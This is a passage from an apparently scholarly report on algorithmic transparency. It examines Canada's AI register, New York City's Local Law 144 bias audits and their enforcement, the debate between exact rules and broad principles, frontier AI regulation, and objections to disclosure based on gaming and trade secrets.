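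Canada could draw on other governments' registers to improve its own. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish structured descriptions of the AI in their services. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common template for describing their algorithmic tools. Scassa considers the British register a useful example for Canada because of this standard format, which makes tools easier to compare. Experience with model cards suggests, however, that a common template doesn't guarantee informative answers. The Dutch national register lists the specific data points a system uses, which the Canadian one does not. It also has 13 entries on policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing. The Dutch example shows that at least some of the gaps Das and colleagues found depend on the choice of fields, although they suggest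 treating those gaps as a general problem with registers.

Scassa recommends that the register link to published impact assessments and show whether, and at what point, a human reviews each system's work. The links would be easy to add because departments already have to publish the assessments. She also wants forms with carefully defined terms, so that institutions interpret each field the same way. Some secrecy may be reasonable for national security or particular fraud detectors, but she sees a strong public interest in disclosing police use of facial recognition.

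A second version is due by the end of 2026, and officials were drafting it in June, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The government has promised to include information on how developers trained each model and on measures for quality assurance, accountability and bias. This would fill several of the gaps if institutions give specific answers. The commitment doesn't explicitly mention redress. Adding a field for it would take little work for systems under the Directive, since departments must already tell people how to challenge a decision.

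## New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City requires employers to publish how the software they use to screen job applicants treats different groups of people, and it specifies how to calculate this. Canada's register has no field for such information. The City Council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Nothing in the law or the city's rules suggests that they were based on the FAT/ML principles. The department that enforces the law describes the required calculation as consistent with federal hiring guidelines.

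### What employers must publish

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The vendor has no duty under the law, although it can arrange an audit that several customers share.

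The details are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data;
- the number of applicants in each group, the rate at which the tool selected them or gave them high scores, and the impact ratio;
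- the number of people whose race or sex is unknown;
- the date on which the employer began using the tool.

Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that software will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

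### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. Auditors also calculate the ratio for seven categories of race and ethnicity and, as in a model card, for combinations of groups.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In one of the department's examples, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit". Of 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median (75%), compared with 3 of 12 Asian women (25%), which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. One more high score among the women would have raised their ratio to 0.44, so readers should be cautious about ratios for small groups.

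Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. A ratio below 0.8 falls short of the federal four-fifths rule, but the department's 2023 FAQ confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the published ratio might help a rejected applicant sue.

Fairness measures can conflict, and the city has chosen one for everybody. Selection rates are easier to measure than the error rates in the FAT/ML fairness principle, because an employer can count who got an interview but rarely learns whether the people it rejected would have been good at the job. But a ratio of 1 between two groups' selection rates doesn't show that the software chose well in either group.

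Comparing scores with the median can also miss differences that matter to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Auditors did not always follow the formula. No impact ratio should exceed 1, because a group's rate can't be higher than the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group.

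Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and the formula simply leaves these people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

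The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected every one. Suppose it selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The women's rate could be as low as 40/150 (27%) or as high as 90/150 (60%). With the men's rate at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

With these limits, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is probably the more useful estimate.

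Employers may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies if they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. An auditor may use test data if there are too few real cases, and the department sets no requirements for how to create it. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores can't reveal anything about the tool.

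### How the city defined "substantially assist"

The law doesn't define "substantially assist or replace", so the department had to define it in its rules. Under the first draft, from September 2022, the law would apply to an employer that relied on the software's output alone, gave the output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

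After two rounds of comments from employers, vendors, auditors and advocacy groups, the final rule of April 2023 kept the three parts but dropped "or modify". This is a large change because a score that moves a candidate from third place to sixth modifies a recruiter's conclusion without necessarily overruling it. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the public comments by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, found that industry lobbying shaped the definition, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues.

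The second part leads to odd results. Suppose a company gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decision, an interview 30% and a written test 30%. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the company drops the test and gives the score and the interview 50% each, the score matters more than before, but it no longer outweighs every other criterion. The company can then stop publishing audits, as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule anyone.

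The final definition is fairly exact, and an investigator with the company's files could often apply it. But the weights are internal to the company, which decides for itself whether it passes the threshold. It doesn't have to publish its reasons or even tell the department that it considers itself exempt. Two employers can use the same product on the same applicant, and only one of them may have to notify her.

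### A search of 391 employers' websites

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested how the law worked in practice. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse staff.

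| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures suggest widespread noncompliance but don't prove it. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on a website. The right-hand column below shows how the city's rules apply to each.

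| Possible reason | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it has applied the definition wrongly |
| It sent applicants the notice by email or post | Not over the notice, but it must still post the audit |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the place must be "clear and conspicuous" |
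| It doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |

When an employer hasn't posted an audit, the public can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

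Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some may well have been right. One company that used such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they examined. Their sample was larger and later, but they also counted audits rather than individual ratios. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single one below 0.8 puts it in the 53% even if all the others are high.

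Some evidence suggests that employers hold back unfavourable results. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* reported that many tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

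The exact formula probably gives employers more reason to use the law's loose scope to claim exemption. A lawyer for rejected applicants would look for a low impact ratio, and posting one gives the employer no protection under federal law. An employer that declares itself exempt publishes nothing and is unlikely to be challenged. Even an employer that broke the law every day for a year would owe at most about $547,500, which could be less than the cost of a discrimination suit. If the law had required only a vague assurance of fairness, employers would have had less reason to avoid it, but applicants would have learned nothing from their compliance.

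### The record of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

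The department relied mainly on complaints, but when auditors posing as complainants phoned the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls didn't reach the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

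All 32 companies had published an audit, so the 17 potential violations were among employers that had at least partly accepted the law. Neither figure shows how many of the employers that published no audit should have done so. The Comptroller's staff also looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and complaints, which could help identify some of those employers.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because the lack of a posted audit can't prove whether an employer is exempt or in breach. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor yearly audits, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

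It's also unclear whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues argue that the law gives it no such power, whereas the Comptroller, according to Timko and Schmidt, considers proactive enforcement permissible. Anyone can check a public website for an out-of-date audit, but an investigator needs to know how an employer weighs its hiring criteria to find out whether it has wrongly declared itself exempt.

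Enforcement may become tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert assesses the department's work in general and isn't yet evidence of more cases under Local Law 144.

### The law as a first step

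Supporters of the law can point out that some government had to go first. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law "first-in-the-nation" and notes that states and cities must regulate AI without broad national legislation. Shortly before enforcement began, IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* called specifying an audit a "herculean task" and predicted that the attempt would provide useful lessons.

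Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also think it is making some first steps. It makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. The company that stopped using them in New York is an example, though applicants benefit only if the people who replaced the software are less biased. Nobody has to publish an impact ratio for human recruiters, so applicants who would prefer a person can't compare recruiters with the software.

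The critics doubt that these are real audits. After interviewing 16 experts and practitioners, Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. An audit needn't cover age or disability, and an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), add that the rules leave auditors to decide what access they need to the software and how to interpret the evidence.

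Several of these faults have simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send each audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. They had spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. A public collection would preserve the old figures, but it would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt.

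To solve that problem, Wright and colleagues propose defining the tools by what they do. The law would apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the result. An investigator would then need to know only which product a company uses. But employers would no longer have a legal reason to rely less on the score. A smaller reform would keep the present definition but require every employer that screens applicants with software to publish the weight it gives the result. Applicants could then see why an employer considered itself exempt, and the department would have a specific claim to check.

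## How precise a disclosure principle should be

New York City gave employers an exact formula for reporting on the fairness of their hiring software, when it could have asked only for evidence that the software was fair. Anyone who drafts a disclosure principle faces a similar choice. The FAT/ML Principles for Accountable Algorithms leave terms open so that their meaning can depend on context. IEEE 7001 needed definitions that fitted every system and were still testable, which its drafters struggled to write. Legal scholars have debated for decades how exact a text should be, mostly in other areas such as tax and nursing homes.

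### Agreement that hides disagreement

Brent Mittelstadt made an influential case against relying on abstract principles in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). At least 84 initiatives had published AI principles by then, and Mittelstadt thought their apparent agreement hid deep political and moral differences. For example, Eastmere's vendor and a tenants' group could both endorse "meaningful explanations". The vendor might mean a list of risk factors for investigators, while the tenants might mean a letter they could use in an appeal, and they would discover the difference only when someone had to write the explanation.

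Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, whose ethical principles are just as abstract. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health. They also have a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish them. AI developers lack all of these, so Mittelstadt doubts that principles will work as well in AI.

But a vague principle can become exact later. The Atlantic Council (2021) uses informed consent in medicine as an example of a general ethical concept that acquired enough content to guide action. It began with the idea that people should decide what happens to their own bodies, and courts, hospitals and ethics committees have since worked out what a doctor has to explain, and to whom. This only partly answers Mittelstadt, who finds that AI lacks such institutions. He shows that somebody has to make abstract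 principles specific, but not that the people who write them have to do it. A vague text may also be the only one that everybody will sign. If the thirteen FAT/ML authors had needed to agree on one fairness measure, they might have published nothing.

The political scientist Staffan Lindberg gives another reason for exactness. According to *Designing Accountable Systems*, he holds that accountability requires "standard or measurable expectations", since nobody can judge conduct without knowing what is acceptable. He also separates punishing someone for failing to explain an action from punishing them for the action itself. An exact disclosure duty is enough to punish a failure to explain. If Eastmere had to publish its false positive rates and didn't, a regulator could fine it. But to fine the council for having rates that were too high, the regulator would need a limit on the rates, which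 no disclosure principle provides, however exact.

### Traceability

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Joshua Kroll proposes traceability as a principle that is easier to check than accountability. He calls a system traceable if people can establish how it worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. He collected versions of this principle from policy documents around the world, derived software requirements from them, and matched the requirements to existing tools.

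An auditor can test traceability by choosing one feature of a system and asking for its history. At Eastmere, for example, the auditor could check whether the council has a record of who set the cut-off score of 70, when, and on what evidence. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that standards and regulation are converging on this kind of record-keeping, including the automatic logs that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

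Kroll found gaps in his own survey between what traceability requires and what the available tools can do, so a requirement that is clear enough to check can still be hard to meet.

A complete record may also fail to show whether a decision was justified, which is the most important question. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which is about software written by AI agents, quotes a technical definition under which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". It argues that nothing in the record determines whether that reason is good. Eastmere's file might show that a manager approved the cut-off of 70 after reading a two-page test report. An auditor could confirm every detail without learning whether 70 was a sensible choice. The file would still help the tenants, who would know whose decision to dispute and which report to ask for.

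### The cost of rules and broad norms

Open wording is easy to write, which may help explain why there are so many sets of AI principles. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice between rules and broad norms largely in terms of cost. (The "standards" in the title are broad norms, not technical standards such as IEEE 7001.) Legislators who write a rule have to work out its content before they publish it. With a broad norm they can skip much of that work, but companies then have to work out what the norm requires, and officials or judges have to decide whether the companies did enough.

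Suppose that a disclosure rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a broad norm costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. After *n* uses, the totals are:

Rule: 100 + *n*

Broad norm: 10 + 4*n*

The totals are equal when 90 = 3*n*, or after 30 uses. From then on the rule is cheaper.

| Number of uses | Rule | Broad norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 410 |

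On these figures, a disclosure duty should be a rule if it covers thousands of ordinary systems and a broad norm if it covers a few unusual ones.

The result changes if the technology moves so fast that legislators have to rewrite the rule every year. With 20 uses a year, the rule costs 120 annually. After the first year, the norm costs only 80 a year, provided its wording still makes sense. Rewriting the rule every year would be worthwhile only if it were used at least 34 times a year.

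The norm can also become cheaper to apply. If courts or regulators publish their decisions, people can look up how similar cases were decided. Suppose that after ten decisions each further use costs 1 instead of 4. The norm then costs 40 + *n* in total, and the rule never becomes as cheap. This advantage requires somebody with authority to decide cases, and nobody does so under a voluntary principle like FAT/ML's. A company that applies it in ten years will therefore have no more guidance than the first one did.

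Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act on what a law requires when they can find out cheaply what that is. A small software vendor can learn that it must publish two error rates by reading a rule that says so. Under a duty to be "appropriately transparent", it might have to pay a lawyer to interpret the duty, and it may guess instead.

The totals in the example also don't show who bears the costs. Legislators who choose the norm save 90, but companies, regulators and the people affected bear the cost of interpreting it. A voluntary norm may seem to cost little only because companies don't work out what it means. The totals also omit the harm from badly fitting rules. A rule that requires disclosure of error rates by age costs little to apply, but it will miss a system that mostly wrongs disabled people.

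### Detail and timing

People who call a principle vague may mean that it distinguishes too few kinds of behaviour, or that it leaves its content to be decided later. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats these as separate properties. A rule set in advance can be simple, and a judge applying a broad norm can draw fine distinctions. The table gives invented examples for software that flags benefit claims.

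| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Content fixed in advance | Publish the share of honest claimants whom the software flags | Publish that share for 12 age bands and four types of benefit |
| Content settled afterwards | A tribunal decides only whether the claimant could understand the explanation | A tribunal also weighs what she stood to lose, the cost of a better explanation and the risk of fraud |

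A short rule can still give a drafter certainty. The simple rule in the table is one line, and a council knows in advance what it has to publish. The long version takes more work to follow, but it would show an age gap that is not visible in a single figure.

### When principles give more certainty

Most of these arguments assume that rules are at least more predictable than principles. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian scholar John Braithwaite accepts this only for conduct that is simple and stable and involves little money. He argues that principles can give more certainty when conduct is complex and changing and involves large economic interests.

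Tax law illustrates his reasoning. When a legislature writes a rule against one way of avoiding tax, advisers design a scheme just outside it. The legislature adds another rule, which creates new boundaries to exploit. After enough rounds, nobody can confidently predict how the rules apply to a new scheme. A principle against arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax also covers new schemes.

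A disclosure rule could have the same problem. If a law required error rates for every "machine-learning model", a vendor could copy its model's behaviour into a fixed points table and claim that the law no longer applied. A principle requiring that people be able to find out how often a system wrongly flags them would cover both versions.

Braithwaite also draws on studies of nursing-home inspections. Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards, while American inspectors used hundreds of specific rules. The Australian ratings were more consistent. An inspector can't check hundreds of rules properly on one visit, so different inspectors concentrate on different rules.

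However, these inspectors visited the homes and discussed their judgements with colleagues and staff. A broad principle is unlikely to produce consistent results when each company interprets it alone. Braithwaite prefers a binding principle backed by non-binding rules, with regular discussion between regulators and the people they regulate. For example, a law might require councils to give tenants a useful explanation, and official guidance might list what a good letter normally contains. A council could depart from the list if it showed that its own letter worked as well.

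The EU's harmonised standards have a similar relationship to the AI Act. Guidance that a regulator can easily revise would partly address Högberg's worry that standards fix the meaning of transparency, but not her worry about who writes the standards.

### Frontier AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It recommends starting mainly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies follow them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. It argues that the requirements should probably become more specific over time.

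They don't think every requirement in a law should be equally specific. A requirement can be more specific when people understand the risk and know what would reduce it, when legal certainty matters, and when companies' interests differ from the public's. They applied these tests to nine safety practices, five of which appear below.

| Practice | Suggested wording | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on when a model is too dangerous to develop or release | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
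| Testing for dangerous abilities | Abstract | Best practices don't exist yet |
| Security | In between | Details matter, but national security experts know a lot |
| Labelling AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Reporting and sharing information | Quite specific | The categories are fairly clear, and companies have reasons to withhold information |

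Disclosure is one of the areas where Schuett and colleagues want exact wording from the start. They would let regulators write it, because regulators routinely collect information and are less likely than standards bodies to be influenced by industry.

Their reasoning is more persuasive on companies' incentives than on how clear the categories are. They cite the wide use of model cards, but a shared set of headings doesn't settle what belongs under each. They also describe testing for dangerous abilities as "more art than science". Even if a law required companies to publish their test results in an exact format, nobody might be able to compare the figures, because each company could have tested differently. It would help if the law also required an equally exact account of the method, including how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

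Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is coarse and that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of their assumptions are wrong. One of these assumptions is that regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That seems plausible for a regulator with access to the company, but much less so for one that sees only what the company publishes.

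Regulation does not always become more specific with experience. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents. Exact rules can also be gamed. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them than on the road. An AI company could similarly improve the figure it had to report without improving the product.

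California has since enacted a law that combines open-ended safety requirements with exact reporting deadlines. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they choose their own thresholds. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, which makes the published promises enforceable but also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

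### Seeing a system and governing it

Some critics think exact wording is the wrong thing to debate. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that people who can see inside a system don't necessarily understand it, and may have no power to change it. Disclosure can even conceal important facts when an organisation buries them in detail. They want people to look at the whole system, including the institutions and people around the code.

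More exact disclosure could make this worse. Eastmere could publish the weight of each of the 40 facts in its model to four decimal places. A tenant would learn nothing she could use, and the council could say it had disclosed everything.

But people can rarely govern something they can't see at all. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) treats transparency as necessary for finding out who is responsible for a harm and what caused it, but not sufficient for accountability. The paper revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. They include "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a result, and the habit of excusing errors as unavoidable "bugs". Exact disclosure can help with both. Naming who set the cut-off makes it harder for a vendor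 and a council to blame each other, and publishing an error rate lets people check whether the software is doing worse than its makers promised.

Ananny and Crawford's objection is strongest against disclosure that readers cannot act on. A drafter could take this into account by asking what recipients could do with each item disclosed.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, has a similar concern about power but still favours disclosure. He argues that systems are opaque because the people who control them choose to make or keep them so. These people must have had reasons for deciding that their system was good enough for its purpose. He thinks they should disclose those reasons, along with their assumptions and choices, rather than explain each decision the system makes.

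Kroll's example is a lending model that has learned that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. An exact explanation could show an applicant how much her coat counted, but it wouldn't reveal that the model is badly designed, since good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. A lender that had to defend its choice of inputs would have more trouble hiding that flaw. Kroll also considers software tests among the best documentation of a system, because they record what its makers expected it to do. His proposal is useful because it changes what a text should be exact about. Its weakness is that a company writes the case for its own product, so somebody else has to be able to challenge that case.

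In *CounterFAccTual* (2022), Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald argue that the FAccT research field undermines its own principles by concentrating on how people design systems, when most of what determines fairness happens after an organisation starts using them. They use the term "metadata maximalism" for the strategy of attaching more and more documentation to datasets and models in the hope that downstream users will act responsibly. Datasheets and model cards are obvious examples, and even a complete one doesn't oblige anyone to read it or give anyone a right to complain.

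This is a good argument against relying on developers' documents, but not for making them vaguer. A council can more easily write a model card's stated limits into its contract with the vendor if those limits are exact. Legislators can also place a disclosure duty on the organisation that uses a system, but they would then need to specify who must act more exactly than the FAT/ML phrase "algorithm creators" does.

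### Gaming

Organisations often object that exact disclosure would help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a disclosure seriously increases this risk only if four conditions hold:

- the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation really wants to know;
- the disclosure concerns something people can change;
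- changing it is worth the cost to them;
- the change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

Organisations can apply this test to each piece of information instead of to the whole system. The table shows this for some invented details of Eastmere's software.

| Information | Could a tenant use it to cheat? |
|---|---|
| False positive rates for each age group | No, because knowing them doesn't change her score |
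| The source of the training data | No, because she can't change it |
| Her age affects the score | Hardly, because the council can check her date of birth |
| Incomplete paperwork raises the score | No, because sending complete papers makes her claim easier to verify |
| Declared savings above a certain sum raise the score | Yes, if she can understate them and the council doesn't check |

Only the last item gives the council a good reason for secrecy, and the council could remove most of the danger by checking bank records. The four conditions go further than Diakopoulos's argument about criteria people can't control, because an organisation can use them to work out which facts it can safely reveal even when people control some of the others.

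The test isn't perfect, because people may be able to lie about characteristics they can't change. Cofone and Strandburg cite research in which people misrepresent traits such as these to benefit from fairness-aware algorithms. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent gaming either. Uber drivers used online communities to work out how to game the company's system, and Uber had to keep closing the loopholes.

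### Trade secrets

A company may also object that competitors would copy whatever it disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy can encourage innovation by giving a company time to recover its investment, but they think this argument is often weak for decision-making software. If a council commissions a system from a vendor, the price can already cover development, and if the council builds the system itself, it does not need to recover its investment through sales. The argument is more plausible for a ready-made product sold to many customers.

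The vendor of a specially built system may have offered a low price because it hoped to sell a similar system to other councils. It could reasonably reply that it would charge the first council more if disclosure made copying easier. The council can find out how much this transparency would cost by asking for bids with and without disclosure.

Cofone and Strandburg also point out that trade secrecy normally has limits, because a competitor can buy an industrial product, take it apart and work out how it was made. A competitor can't do this with software that a council runs on its own computers, especially without the data behind it. The secret can therefore last much longer than the vendor's investment justifies. Buyers may also be unable to judge the software's quality even after using it, so secrecy may reward a vendor for a bad product.

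### Different disclosures for different audiences

Cofone and Strandburg treat disclosure as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has its own interests. The public is the principal, and an organisation that uses decision-making software is its agent. This includes private companies, because laws such as bans on discrimination give them duties to the public. Disclosure exposes the organisation to embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefits go to others. The organisation will therefore tend to exaggerate the dangers of gaming and copying, so it shouldn't be the one to decide what to reveal.

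They propose tailoring disclosure to three audiences: the people the system judges, the general public and competitors. An organisation might give sensitive details only to an oversight body and publish facts that carry little risk. Error rates are among the safest facts to publish because they don't reveal how to cheat or copy the system. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or are mostly of one type, there would be a legal presumption in favour of more disclosure unless the organisation could justify the pattern.

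The gap between Eastmere's false positive rates for younger and older tenants would probably trigger this presumption. The council might honestly be able to explain the gap by citing Chouldechova's result, because such a gap can be unavoidable when alarms are equally reliable for both groups. It would still have to give that explanation, and the oversight body could examine the evidence for it.

The proposal depends heavily on the oversight body. Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to it leads to accountability, though they acknowledge that achieving this is a complex problem. An understaffed body could receive every detail and do nothing, and the public would know less than if the organisation had published the details. The audiences also overlap, because a tenant is a member of the public and may work for a competitor.

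Someone must also decide how large a gap triggers the presumption. Kaplow's reasoning supports a numerical threshold, since every organisation would have to apply the test regularly and would benefit from knowing the answer in advance. A broad norm may work better for deciding what the organisation must then reveal and to whom, because that depends on the system and would come up less often.
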